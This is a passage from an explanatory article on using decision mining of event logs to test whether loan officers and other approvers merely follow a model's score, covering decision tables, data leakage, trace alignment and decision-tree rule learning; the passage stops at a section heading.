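# Testing from event logs whether human approvers merely follow a model's score

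## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

Many lenders, universities and public agencies have a statistical model score each case before a person formally decides it. On paper, the person's approval makes the decision a human one. Whether that is true in practice depends on whether the person weighs the case or passes along the model's result, which no outsider can observe. However, the organisation usually has records of past decisions, often thousands of them. One way to investigate the question is to apply decision mining, a technique for finding the rules behind recorded choices, to those records.

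### One loan application

When a small business applies for a loan, its application is a *case*, meaning one run through the process from submission to closure. A model turns the applicant's data into a *score*, the number a case receives before any person decides. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), guidance from a US bank regulator, describes a consumer's credit score as an estimate of risk at one point in time, and warns that scores simplify and are at best approximate. Software then compares the score with a threshold and displays a *recommendation*, which is the proposed action. If the threshold is 600, the recommendation is "approve" for scores of 600 or above and "refuse" for scores below 600.

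A loan officer, the *approver*, opens the file and clicks one of two buttons. The place where the process divides is a *branch point* (process-mining papers usually call it a decision point). If the officer's choice differs from the recommendation, the decision is an *override*.

Real workflows are more complicated, as at the Chinese online lender studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables and produces a report with a recommendation, a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application before deciding.

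These steps leave an *event log*, a record of the steps taken in each case, with times, people and data. For one application, the log might show that the form arrived at 9:02 with figures for income and debt, the model produced a score of 640 at 9:03, and officer 17 opened the file at 10:15 and approved it at 10:16. It will not show what the officer read in that minute, or what a manager had said about approvals that morning. What an officer learns in a meeting enters the log only if somebody writes it down. Such data are therefore *partial*. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) uses this term and describes logs as traces shaped by policies, incentives and missing observations.

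*Decision mining* uses an event log to learn which recorded data predict the path a case takes at a branch point. Rozinat and van der Aalst set out the method in *Decision Mining in Business Processes* (2006), using the example of an insurance claim. At one branch point, a claim goes to either a full check or a quicker check of the policy alone. They built a *decision table* with one row, called an *observation instance*, for each past claim. Each row held the facts known before the branch and the path the claim then took. A learning algorithm recovered the rule that claims above 500 on a normal policy went to the full check and all others went to the quick one. The method can find such a rule even if nobody has written it down.

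In the loan process, the columns would be income, debts, the score and anything else the log recorded before the officer's click. If the mined rule is "approve at 600 or above", and no other column improves the prediction, then the score alone predicts the officer's choice. How much this shows depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases with the most common outcome. If 90% of applications are approved, always guessing "approve" is right 90% of the time without using the score.

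### Agreement, following and merely following

A good prediction still leaves open why the officer chose as they did. Three terms keep the possibilities apart.

*Agreement* means that the approver's outcome matches the recommendation, for whatever reason, and anyone with the log can count it. *Following* means that the score or recommendation causes the outcome, so changing it while keeping the rest of the file the same would change the outcome. *Merely following* is a stronger condition, in which the facts of the case affect the outcome only through the score or recommendation. Two applicants with the same score then get the same answer, however different their files are.

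The outcome is a function *f*(*x*, *r*) of the facts *x* and the recommendation *r*. Agreement means observing that *f*(*x*, *r*) = *r* in cases that occurred. The officer follows in a case if *f*(*x*, approve) differs from *f*(*x*, refuse), and merely follows if, in addition, *f* depends only on *r*. An officer can therefore follow without merely following. For example, if an officer relies on the score but refuses an occasional applicant with doubtful accounts, both the score and the facts affect the outcome.

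The distinction is hard to draw from a log, as two imaginary officers show. Officer A copies the recommendation, while Officer B ignores it and reads the file.

| Application | Score | Recommendation | Recorded outcome, A and B alike | A under the opposite recommendation | B under the opposite recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | 710 | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
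| Modest income, no arrears | 630 | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| High debt, recent arrears | 540 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| No verifiable income | 450 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |

Both officers have 100% agreement, and their logs are identical. The officers differ only in the last two columns, which describe decisions that never took place. The test is difficult mostly because no algorithm can recover those columns from the first four.

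Psychologists and computer scientists who study reliance on advice face the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reliance by comparing a person's initial decision, the AI advice and the final decision. A person who first leans towards refusal, sees "approve" and switches has probably responded to the advice, while one who still refuses has not. The paper notes that nobody can infer reliance when the initial decision already matches the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly notes that measuring only alignment with the AI does not reveal how the advice influenced the person. Reliance is harder to infer from the loan log than from these experiments, because the log normally holds no initial decision. The officer sees the recommendation on opening the file.

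Human decisions can correlate strongly with a model's score even when the people making them barely follow it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Two similarly accurate models had scored every applicant, and the officers saw the score from one of them, chosen at random. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, a pattern that a decision miner would detect. But among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect could still be about one point, which would matter where only 5.44% of applicants are admitted. The university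 also used no threshold, so the result does not directly apply to a lender whose screen displays "approve" or "refuse".

### Four explanations of high agreement

Suppose an officer agrees with the recommendation in 97 cases out of 100. People worry that the officer is copying it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says a person might rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case, or because they want to minimise their own responsibility by following the computer's advice. Copying can also be partial. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. An officer might form a quick impression, see that the recommendation matches it, and stop reading.

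But the officer may have judged every case independently and agreed with the model because both used the same evidence. Low income and recent arrears lower the score, and they also make a careful lender less likely to approve the loan. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two things agree without either influencing the other. Here the common cause is the evidence available to both model and officer, and it fully explains why Officer B in the table agrees with the model.

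A binding house rule is a third possibility. An undated article on BankersOnline advises lenders to stop overrides, arguing that a properly developed scoring system should beat judgement and that an officer's instincts may bring in discrimination. If a bank adopts that policy, its officers agree with the model because they must. In the causal sense, they merely follow the score, since a different recommendation would have produced a different outcome. But the log can't show how diligent they are, because the bank has given them no choice. A house rule can also produce agreement when officers don't follow the score. If the bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, and the model has learned that pattern from past decisions, then officer and model will agree on those applicants even if the officer never looks at the score.

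Finally, the cases may be easy. A copier, a careful judge and a written rule will all give the same answer to an applicant with no income who asks for a large loan. In the admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues found that even their two models disagreed least at the extremes of the scale, where admission or rejection was clearest, and most in the middle. A log full of easy cases will show very high agreement, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the officer works.

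Approvers who do their job well may still agree with the model most of the time. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan evaluators and an accurate algorithm. Accepting the algorithm's recommendation was usually sensible. The gains from human involvement came from a relatively small set of cases in which evaluators caught a specific error, and excessive disagreement made decisions worse. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence of negligence, at least when the model is good.

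High agreement is also not inevitable. At the Chinese lender, the AI had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans that officers approved. That figure covers only approved loans, so it is not the override rate across all applications. The company had brought officers back partly because its model was rejecting too many applicants, so approving loans against the model's recommendation served a commercial purpose.

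### Who decides in form and who decides in effect

The four explanations matter outside statistics because the person who signs a decision may not be the one who makes it. The *formal decision-maker* is the person whose approval the process requires, and the *effective decision-maker* is whoever determines the decision. If officers merely follow the score, the effective decision-makers are the people who built the model and set the threshold.

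*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate" from a "switch". A gate is a mandatory sign-off. No decision comes out without it, so the human is a necessary part of the causal chain even if the click has become routine. With a switch, the process runs by default and a human can step in to stop or change it. The loan officer is a gate, but an officer can be necessary for a decision and still have no effect on which decision it is, as when they approve whenever the screen shows "approve". Baum and Laux add that two people in identical causal roles can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. Officer B judges independently and Officer A judges through the system, a difference that an organisation chart will not show.

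Whether approvers merely follow the score can affect how European data protection law treats a decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as based solely on automated processing if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". *Humanwashing* (2026) raises the concern that decisions with nominal human involvement may fall outside the law's protections for automated decisions.

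The difference affects what a refused applicant can usefully do. If the officer weighed the file, it makes sense to submit a missing document and ask for a second look. If the officer just followed the score, appealing to the same officer will probably achieve little, and the useful objections concern the data, the model or the threshold. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the system, and that it also matters whether the person being judged can still understand and question the judgement. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the judgement behind it. An officer could then be blamed for an error that began in the model.

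### Two literatures that have hardly met

The test borrows from two bodies of research. One of them, decision mining, supplies the method for real logs and is still developing. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each decision point, both to predict the next step and to give a rule that explains the prediction. Such studies identify which data predict the path, but they do not ordinarily test whether one of those data, the score, influenced the approver's decision.

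Research on reliance addresses this question. It grew out of studies in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with AI as the advisor surged around 2020. This research distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, so a survey of how much officers trust the model would not answer the question. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the recommendation. In everyday use, "follow" can mean just "accept", but the test needs the causal sense, in which the recommendation causes the decision. The evidence also comes mostly from people unlike these officers, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices rather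 than working professionals.

Searches up to early December 2026 found related work but no published study that uses decision mining to test whether human approvers follow a model's score. The closest in aim is a master's thesis, *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, in which Houwer (2020) tried to distinguish human decision points from automated ones in a log of IT support tickets, using a method for detecting bots among online game players. The individual mining steps worked, but the resulting models did not fit together, the data had too few attributes that could distinguish behaviour, and Houwer reports no working experiment.

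Other projects address one half of the problem. *objectivaize measuring performance and biases in augmented business decision systems* proposes measures of automation bias and of resistance to advice, validated in an online study, not on event logs. *What if process predictions are not followed by good recommendations?* (Dees, Leoni and colleagues, 2019) used process mining in a financial organisation to test whether predicting risky cases and intervening would reduce faulty ones. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the number of faults did not fall. The study measured faults, not whether staff had acted on advice. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) mines the behaviour of AI agents, with no human approver. Chen and colleagues have the most similar data, comparing officers' decisions with AI recommendations on real loans, but they measure how much profit the officers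 add or lose and do not mine the rule by which the officers decide.

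## Build a table of past decisions from the event log

Before an algorithm can find a rule, the analyst has to turn the event log into a decision table. Errors at this stage can make a careful approver look like one who merely follows the score, or the reverse, and later calculations will usually not reveal these errors.

### From log to rows

The analyst first finds the branch point. Process miners often draw a process as a *Petri net*, a diagram where boxes represent activities and circles represent the states between them. A token moves through the net as the case advances. A circle with two or more outgoing arrows is a branch point, because the token can leave by only one.

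A loan process usually has several such circles, and the test needs the one where the approver chooses, which is not always the obvious one. In Rozinat and van der Aalst's insurance example, an activity called "Evaluate claim" records a status of "approved" or "rejected", and the net branches only afterwards, towards payment or rejection. Mining that branch gives a perfect rule that approved claims get paid, but the rule only describes what happens after the decision. In a process like this, the analyst should treat the status as the outcome and fill each row with facts logged before the evaluation.

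The analyst next identifies which branch each case took. In the simplest situation, the first activity on each branch has its own name in the log, so an "Approve" event after the branch point means that the case took the approval path. For each attribute, the analyst then attaches the last value logged before the choice, excluding values stored with the decision event itself. *Discovery and Simulation of Data-Aware Business Processes* (López-Pintado, Murashko and Dumas, 2024) points out that event logs record an attribute's value after an activity finishes, so the value beforehand has to come from earlier events.

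Here is an invented log of three loan applications, at a lender with a threshold of 600.

| Application | Time | Event | User | Values written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May, 09:02 | Receive application | system | income 38,000; debt 9,000 |
| 1 | 4 May, 09:03 | Calculate score | system | score 640 |
| 1 | 4 May, 10:15 | Open file | officer 17 | displayed: 640, approve |
| 1 | 4 May, 10:16 | Approve | officer 17 | interest rate 7.9% |
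| 1 | 4 May, 18:00 | Calculate score | system | score 655 |
| 2 | 4 May, 09:20 | Receive application | system | income 24,000; debt 15,000 |
| 2 | 4 May, 09:21 | Calculate score | system | score 570 |
| 2 | 4 May, 11:02 | Open file | officer 22 | displayed: 570, refuse |
| 2 | 4 May, 11:09 | Refuse | officer 22 | reason code 4 |
| 2 | 6 May, 14:30 | Revise application | system | debt 8,000 |
| 2 | 6 May, 14:31 | Calculate score | system | score 610 |
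| 2 | 6 May, 15:10 | Open file | officer 17 | displayed: 610, approve |
| 2 | 6 May, 15:12 | Approve | officer 17 | interest rate 8.4% |
| 3 | 4 May, 09:40 | Receive application | system | income 0; debt 6,000 |
| 3 | 4 May, 09:41 | Calculate score | system | score 410 |
| 3 | 4 May, 09:41 | Refuse | system | reason code 1 |

These sixteen events produce three observation instances.

| Application | Income | Debt | Score displayed | Recommendation | Approver | Path taken |
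|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 9,000 | 640 | approve | 17 | approve |
| 2, first decision | 24,000 | 15,000 | 570 | refuse | 22 | refuse |
| 2, second decision | 24,000 | 8,000 | 610 | approve | 17 | approve |

The first row has a score of 640, not 655, because officer 17 saw 640. It leaves out the interest rate, which exists only because the officer approved the loan. Application 2 has two rows because officers decided it twice, on different facts. Application 3 has no row because no person decided it.

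Some values never appear among a case's own events. López-Pintado and colleagues distinguish attributes that stay fixed throughout a case, attributes that change during it, and *global* attributes, which all cases share, such as the number of free hospital beds. A lender's threshold is also global. It can change on a day when an application has no events, so the analyst has to look it up by date.

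### What the log must record

According to *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025), the only mandatory fields in an ordinary event log are a case identifier, an activity and a timestamp. Such a log may omit both the score and the officer. To test whether approvers follow a score, an organisation should record at least the following.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
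|---|---|---|
| Score as displayed | The number on the approver's screen, saved at that moment | A later score may include information that the approver never had |
| Model version | The version that produced the score | Two versions can score the same applicant differently |
| Threshold | The cut-off in force at the time | A score of 610 means "approve" at a threshold of 600 and "refuse" at 620 |
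| Recommendation | The proposed action as displayed | The software may apply extra rules, so the score and threshold may not reproduce it |
| Exposure | Whether the approver saw the score or recommendation, and when | Nobody can follow advice that they had not yet seen |
| Approver | A personal identifier, or a marker for an automatic decision | Pooled data can hide one copier among careful colleagues |
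| Documents available | Each document in the file, with its arrival time | The approver could not have used a payslip that arrived the next day |
| Final outcome | The approver's own decision, separate from later events | A customer may turn down a loan that the officer approved |

Exposure is probably the hardest of these to record. Opening a file does not prove that the officer looked at the score, particularly if the score is on a second tab. Similarly, a list of documents does not prove that the officer looked at them.

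The analyst also needs a written definition of each field, because a field's name can mislead. One example comes from the loan log in *BPI Challenge 2017* (van Dongen, 2017), which was published for process-mining researchers and covers applications made through a Dutch financial institution's online system in 2016. *BPI Challenge 2017 Process Variability Analysis over Offers* (Bolt, 2017) reports that the "Accepted" field was true for 30,136 of the 42,995 loan offers (70%), although only 40% of offers ever reached the accepted state. According to a reply in *Meaning of Columns Selected and Accepted*, a thread on the user forum of the process-mining toolkit ProM, the field indicates whether the offer is "still acceptable", and a manual override is possible if it is not. The bank also assesses an application several times. The field therefore resembles a running recommendation more than an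 outcome, and Bolt sensibly counted an offer as accepted only if the log contained the acceptance event.

### Values from after the decision

*Leakage* occurs when a predictor contains information about the outcome that did not exist when the approver decided. Suppose an officer sees a score of 590 and the recommendation "refuse", asks for a recent payslip, and approves the loan. A clerk enters the payslip, and the model recalculates the score as 620. If the table holds the latest score, the officer's override looks like agreement. If the system has overwritten the score the officer saw, the analyst can try to reproduce it by running the old model version on the old data. If that fails, the analyst can't tell from this case whether the officer agreed with the recommendation.

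The 2017 loan log may have a related problem. About 64% of its offers had a credit score of 0, which Bolt assumed meant "not yet evaluated" because no scores lay just above it. Every returned offer with a score above 0 went on to acceptance. If Bolt is right, a positive score may partly show that an application had got far enough for someone to evaluate it. Yet a rule mined from the log can easily make it look as if the lender decided by score. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) reports such a rule from the same offers, with acceptance above a score of 324 as one of its conditions and an average accuracy of 0.91 at that branch. That threshold may do little more than separate offers that have a score from offers that don't. Before using this log to test approvers, an analyst would have to find out when the system recorded the score.

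Sometimes an organisation records the score differently depending on the outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public data from the online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications from 2012. The data give a FICO score, a widely used US credit score, for each rejected application, but only a score interval from the time the loan was made for each issued loan. The study replaced each interval with its midpoint. Rejected applications also show the full amount requested, while issued loans may show an amount that the credit department had reduced. A learning algorithm could therefore separate accepted from rejected applications partly by how the lender recorded the numbers.

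An attribute recorded as a result of the decision leaks the outcome even more directly. The invented log has two such attributes, the interest rate and the reason code. *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, by de Leoni and Mannhardt, has a similar column in its teaching example, where a loan request goes to a simple assessment, an advanced assessment or neither. In their log, the interest field stays empty until an assessment fills it in. In the printed rows of their table of observation instances, interest is 599 after a simple assessment, 1,020 after an advanced one and blank where staff skipped the assessment. It identifies the branch in each of these rows but cannot have influenced the choice. Their decision tree rightly uses the amount and the verification result instead.

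These leaks can bias the test in either direction. A score that the system updates after the decision will tend to make approvers look like followers. If the table includes an interest rate that exists only for approved loans, its presence predicts approval perfectly, so the score seems to add nothing and an approver who merely followed it appears to have relied on something else.

By default, ProM's *Decision Miner* considers only attributes from activities before the branch point, but the user can widen the scope to the whole case, which lets in values recorded later. An older module of PM4Py, an open-source Python library, does not clear its stored values between cases, so if an application lacks an income figure, its row can inherit the previous applicant's income. Comparing a few dozen rows with the original events by hand should catch errors like this. Counting how often each column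 is filled for approvals and for refusals also helps, because a column that is full for one and empty for the other probably contains values that result from the decision.

Each row should also include the time of the decision. López-Pintado and colleagues learned their rules from the earlier half of each real log and tested them on the later half, so that later cases could not influence the rules.

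### Automatic and repeated decisions

Many systems settle some cases without a person. In *Dotted Chart and Control-Flow Analysis for a Loan Application Process*, Molka, Gilani and Zeng examined an earlier log of 13,087 applications from the same Dutch institution. The system declined 26% of them within a minute of submission. One user in the log, "112", was evidently software, because it worked around the clock and cancelled applications exactly 31 days after they arrived.

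Leaving cases decided by software in the table inflates agreement. Suppose software decides 260 of 1,000 applications by the threshold, and officers agree with the recommendation in 629 of the other 740. The officers' agreement rate is 85%, but the combined table shows 889 agreements out of 1,000, or 89%. A rule mined from that table would also be biased towards the threshold, because the software applied it to about a quarter of the rows.

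The analyst should identify automatic decisions individually rather than by type of activity, because User 112 appears even on three approvals, a step that employees normally performed. Speed alone is a poor criterion because another 14% of applications were refused within a few minutes of an employee looking at them. Those rows belong in the table, since quick human decisions are part of what the test investigates. Removing the automatic cases leaves a set that the score may have helped to select, which matters for any causal conclusion.

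A case can also pass the same branch point more than once, as application 2 did. Rozinat and van der Aalst distinguish three situations:

- If the branch point lies inside a loop, every pass is a new decision and needs its own row.
- If the loop lies further along one of the branches, only the first activity after the branch point reflects the choice. An officer who approves a loan and then changes the instalments three times has made one approval decision.
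- If the choice is whether to repeat a step, the first occurrence does not count. An officer's first request for documents precedes the choice of whether to ask again.

ProM has a function that splits a looping case into separate cases, one for each decision. The table should still keep the original case number, because officer 17 may have known about officer 22's refusal, which would mean the two rows are not independent.

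### Matching an imperfect trace to the process

So far every event has appeared in the right order, but in practice staff skip steps or record them late. An *alignment* matches the recorded events of a case, known as its *trace*, to a path that the process model allows. *Data-Aware Process Mining* (de Leoni and van der Aalst, 2013) describes a version that normally assigns a penalty of 0 when an event matches a step in the model, and 1 when an event has no corresponding step or a step has no corresponding event. The algorithm chooses a path with the lowest total penalty.

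In de Leoni and Mannhardt's loan process, staff must verify each request before assessing it. For one customer, the log contains no verification. The lowest-penalty alignment inserts the missing step, with a penalty of 1.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Credit request | no event | Simple assessment | Inform customer |
| Model | Credit request | Verify | Simple assessment | Inform customer |

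The inserted step has no data, so the verification result becomes *null*, meaning the value is missing. This matters most when a customer renegotiates, because the process requires a new verification each time. Suppose the first verification gave "OK" and staff skipped the second. A program that takes the latest value would carry the old "OK" into the second row, as if somebody had checked the new request. With the alignment, the analyst knows that a verification is missing and can clear the old value. The algorithm printed in the 2013 paper clears all values at the start of each case but keeps the old value when a step is skipped, so analysts may want to check which version their tool uses.

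Another customer's verification came after the assessment and was negative. The assessor could not have used that result, so it does not belong in the row. But two alignments tie for this trace, each making two changes. One inserts a verification before the assessment and ignores the recorded one, which keeps the late result out. De Leoni and Mannhardt show the other, which ignores the recorded assessment and inserts a new one after the verification. Replaying that version with the 2013 algorithm would pair the negative result with a simple assessment, as if the assessor had known of it. Comparing the timestamps of the two recorded events reveals the error.

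Scores need slightly different treatment. If the system fails to rescore a renegotiated loan, the officer's screen may still display the outdated score. In that case the row should keep the old score, since the test concerns the advice the officer received. An analyst should clear the score only if the screen was blank.

Alignments also help with refusals that leave no event. Some systems record approvals and let refused applications lapse, so a table built from recorded decisions would contain only approvals, and no algorithm could learn from it how approvals differ from refusals. To fix this, the analyst can add a *silent step*, which the log never records, to the model and let the alignment insert it wherever a case needs it. Rozinat and van der Aalst's older method instead looks for the next visible event on the branch. It stops if the branches merge first, because an event after that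 point could belong to either branch. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* follows the token from the chosen branch to its next recorded event, and assigns an end-of-case label if there is none.

When the log records no decision, the officer may have refused the application, the applicant may have withdrawn, or the case may still be open. In the log that Molka and colleagues studied, the last application arrived on 29 February 2012 and the last event occurred on 15 March, too soon for the 31-day cancellation to take effect. The analyst should leave out cases that started too late to finish before the log ends, rather than count them as refusals. An unrecorded refusal also has no timestamp, so it is hard to establish what the officer knew at the time.

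An alignment explains a trace with the least possible deviation from the process model, but that explanation may not be the true one. A missing verification may mean that nobody checked the applicant, or that somebody did and the system failed to log it. The method also creates a row when the alignment inserted the decision itself. I would be wary of using such a row to test approvers unless a later event, such as a payout, confirms the outcome.

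De Leoni and van der Aalst tested how well their method works when data is missing. They simulated 3,000 loan cases with seven known rules and deleted events at random, repeating each experiment ten times. With up to 20% of events missing, the method still found all seven rules, and they were almost always correct. At 30% it found six, some with mistakes, and at 40% it found only two. The method may do worse on real logs, because their gaps are often not random. For example, if a system never records refusals, its log shows only approvals.

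### When dropping cases biases the table

De Leoni and Mannhardt give two reasons to use alignments instead of deleting every case that deviates from the process model. First, if most traces contain some small deviation, deletion will leave few rows. Second, a case is still usable if the missing event doesn't affect the attributes relevant to the branch. For example, a missing "Inform customer" event does not change what the officer knew before deciding.

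The larger danger for this test is that deviations from the expected process may be related to how approvers work. An officer who distrusts a recommendation might phone the applicant, reopen an earlier step and then override the model. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 decisions are overrides, and that 100 cases deviate from the expected process, including 40 of the overrides. Deleting the deviant cases leaves 20 overrides in 900 decisions, so the override rate falls from 6% to 2.2% and the officers look much more like copiers than they are. Deletion can also hide copying. If hurried officers skip the verification and accept whatever the model recommends, deleting their cases removes the best evidence of it.

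Dropping cases is safer when the deviation is unrelated to the score, the approver or the outcome, as when a server failure erases everyone's events for an afternoon. The analyst can partly check this by comparing the dropped cases with the rest on scores, approvers and override rates. If the two groups differ, it is better to keep the cases, mark the unreliable values as missing, and test whether the mined rule changes when those cases are left out.

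## Find the rule at the branch and write it as a decision table

Once the table of past decisions is ready, finding the rule is a classification problem: an algorithm learns to use the other columns to predict which path was taken. Rozinat and van der Aalst used decision trees for this in *Decision Mining in ProM* (2006). Trees can handle numbers and missing values, and there are ways to keep them from *overfitting*, which means learning accidents of the training examples. Most later work also uses trees because people can read the resulting rule.

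### How a decision tree learns a rule

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, ending in a *leaf* that predicts one path. The algorithm starts with all the rows and picks the question that best separates the paths. It then repeats this within each resulting group. To measure how mixed a group is, it commonly uses *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the group's cases that took path *k*. With two paths, entropy is 0 if every case took the same one and 1 bit if the cases divide equally. A question's *information gain* is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

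The eight invented claims below follow the insurance rule from the first section, under which a claim gets a full check only if the amount exceeds 500 and the policy is normal.

| Claim | Amount | Policy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | normal | quick |
| 2 | 300 | premium | quick |
| 3 | 450 | normal | quick |
| 4 | 550 | normal | full |
| 5 | 700 | normal | full |
| 6 | 800 | premium | quick |
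| 7 | 900 | normal | full |
| 8 | 1,200 | normal | full |

Four of the eight claims took each branch, so the entropy is 1. Splitting by amount at 500 gives three small claims with entropy 0 and five large ones with entropy 0.722, because one of the large claims had a quick check. The gain is 1 − (5/8 × 0.722) = 0.549. Splitting by policy type gains only 1 − (6/8 × 0.918) = 0.311, so the tree splits on amount first. Policy type then separates the five large claims perfectly.

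Any cut between 450 and 550 would have worked equally well, so these data cannot show whether the limit is 500 or 520. A lender's threshold is equally hard to locate if few scores lie near it.

Information gain also favours columns with many different values. Rozinat and van der Aalst's example kept the customer's ID as a column. If eight different customers made these claims, splitting by ID would put each claim in its own group and gain a full bit, although an ID doesn't help predict the decision on a new customer's claim. To correct for this, C4.5, the algorithm they used, divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes. The ID then scores 1/3 = 0.33 and the amount scores 0.549/0.954 = 0.58, so C4.5 splits on the amount.

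To turn the tree into rules, the analyst joins the conditions along each path with "and". If several leaves predict the same outcome, the analyst joins their paths with "or". The tree above gives a full check if the amount exceeds 500 and the policy is normal, and a quick check if the amount is at most 500 or the policy is premium.

### How a minority can disappear from the rule

A tree grown until every leaf is pure will fit many coincidences in the data. One remedy is to require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. Another is *pruning*, in which the algorithm works up from the bottom of the finished tree and replaces a group of leaves with a single leaf if this does not raise the estimated error on new cases. C4.5 makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a margin to each leaf's observed error rate. The margin is larger for smaller leaves, so even a leaf that fits three cases perfectly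 gets a high estimated error rate.

Both remedies can hide an approver's own judgement, because overrides are often rare. In a hypothetical example, a lender with a threshold of 600 makes 1,000 loan decisions.

| Applications | Number | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 600 or above, no recent arrears | 630 | 624 | 6 |
| Score 600 or above, recent arrears | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Score below 600 | 300 | 9 | 291 |

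Among applicants with high scores, officers refused 43% of those with recent arrears and 1% of the others. A leaf predicts the most common outcome among its cases, which is approval in both groups, so splitting on arrears corrects no predictions, even though it lowers the entropy among high-scoring applicants by 42%, from 0.29 to 0.17 bits. Pruning will normally merge the two leaves. The final rule is "approve at 600 or above, otherwise refuse", which is right 955 times in 1,000, but anyone who reads only the rule will wrongly conclude that officers decide by the score alone.

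The simplest safeguard is to record how many approvals and refusals fall at each leaf of the unpruned tree. The analyst can also give refusals more weight. If each refusal counts twice, the 30 refusals outweigh the 40 approvals, and the leaf for applicants with arrears switches to "refuse". The resulting rule makes 55 errors instead of 45, but it shows where officers tend to depart from the score.

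Missing columns can have the same effect as pruning. Suppose the 30 refused applicants with arrears were exactly those whose income the officers could not verify. If the log records income verification, the tree can isolate them in a leaf where everyone was refused. Without that column, the tree will probably produce a score-only rule, however carefully the officers worked.

### Rules that overlap

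A decision tree can miss a path in a real log in the same way. In *Decision Mining Revisited* (2016), Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues studied a year of hospital records for 1,056 patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening condition usually caused by infection. After blood tests, a patient went to normal care, went to intensive care or was not admitted. An ordinary tree predicted normal care for patients with a lactate measurement and no admission for the rest. No leaf predicted intensive care, so the rule for that path was "false", meaning that no patient ever goes there, even though some patients in the log did.

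The difficulty is that an ordinary tree allows only one path for any combination of facts. Mannhardt and colleagues proposed an algorithm that lets rules overlap:

1. Build an ordinary tree from all the rows, with a minimum number of cases per leaf.
2. At each leaf, collect the cases that took a different path from the predicted one.
3. Build a second tree from those cases alone, and lower the minimum in proportion to their number.
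4. If the second tree has several leaves, combine the conditions of each with those of the original leaf. Add the result, with "or", to the rule for the path that the new leaf predicts.
5. If the second tree has only one leaf, find the most common path among the collected cases and add the original leaf's conditions to its rule. Do this only if the collected cases outnumber the minimum and that path's share of them exceeds a chosen ratio, which was 0.5 in the experiments.
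6. Treat any path that still has no rule as always possible.

In the hospital, the cases collected from the "lactate measured" leaf were patients who had either gone to intensive care or not been admitted. The second tree separated the two groups by low blood pressure.

| Method | Normal care | Intensive care | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | lactate measured | never | lactate not measured |
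| Overlapping rules | lactate measured | lactate measured and low blood pressure | lactate not measured, or lactate measured and no low blood pressure |

A patient with a lactate measurement and low blood pressure can now go to either normal or intensive care. Mannhardt and colleagues think the choice probably depends on circumstances missing from the log.

They judge such rules by two measures. *Place fitness* (a "place" is a circle in the Petri net) is the share of decisions that obey the rule for the path taken:

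fitness = 1 − (decisions that break the rule) / (all decisions)

*Place precision* measures how tightly the rules limit the choice. For each decision, the analyst counts the paths observed in that situation and the paths the rules allow, then divides the total observed by the total allowed. A process model without rules has perfect fitness because no decision can violate it, but its precision is usually poor.

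In tests on 15 branch points from the hospital and an Italian police force's traffic-fine process, the overlapping rules fitted the decisions better than ordinary trees, with only a limited loss of precision on average. They also did better than a cruder repair that allows every path the ordinary tree missed. At one hospital branch with six paths, average precision was 0.58 with overlapping rules and 0.26 with the crude repair.

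The algorithm is much less useful when the only choices are "approve" and "refuse". If a leaf predicts approval, every misclassified case is a refusal, so the second tree has nothing to separate and step 5 applies. With a minimum of 20 cases, the 36 refusals in the loan example would change the rules to "approve at 600 or above" and "refuse at any score". Fitness rises from 0.955 to 0.991, but precision falls from 1 to 1,000/1,700, or 0.59, if every application counts as a separate situation. The new rules correctly show that a high score does not guarantee approval, but they leave out arrears.

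Adding a third path, such as referral to a senior officer, would help only partly, because the second tree would compare refused applicants with referred ones, not with the approved applicants who had similar scores. To find what sets overrides apart, the analyst has to compare them with the other cases in the same leaf.

### Accurate rules that miss the real one

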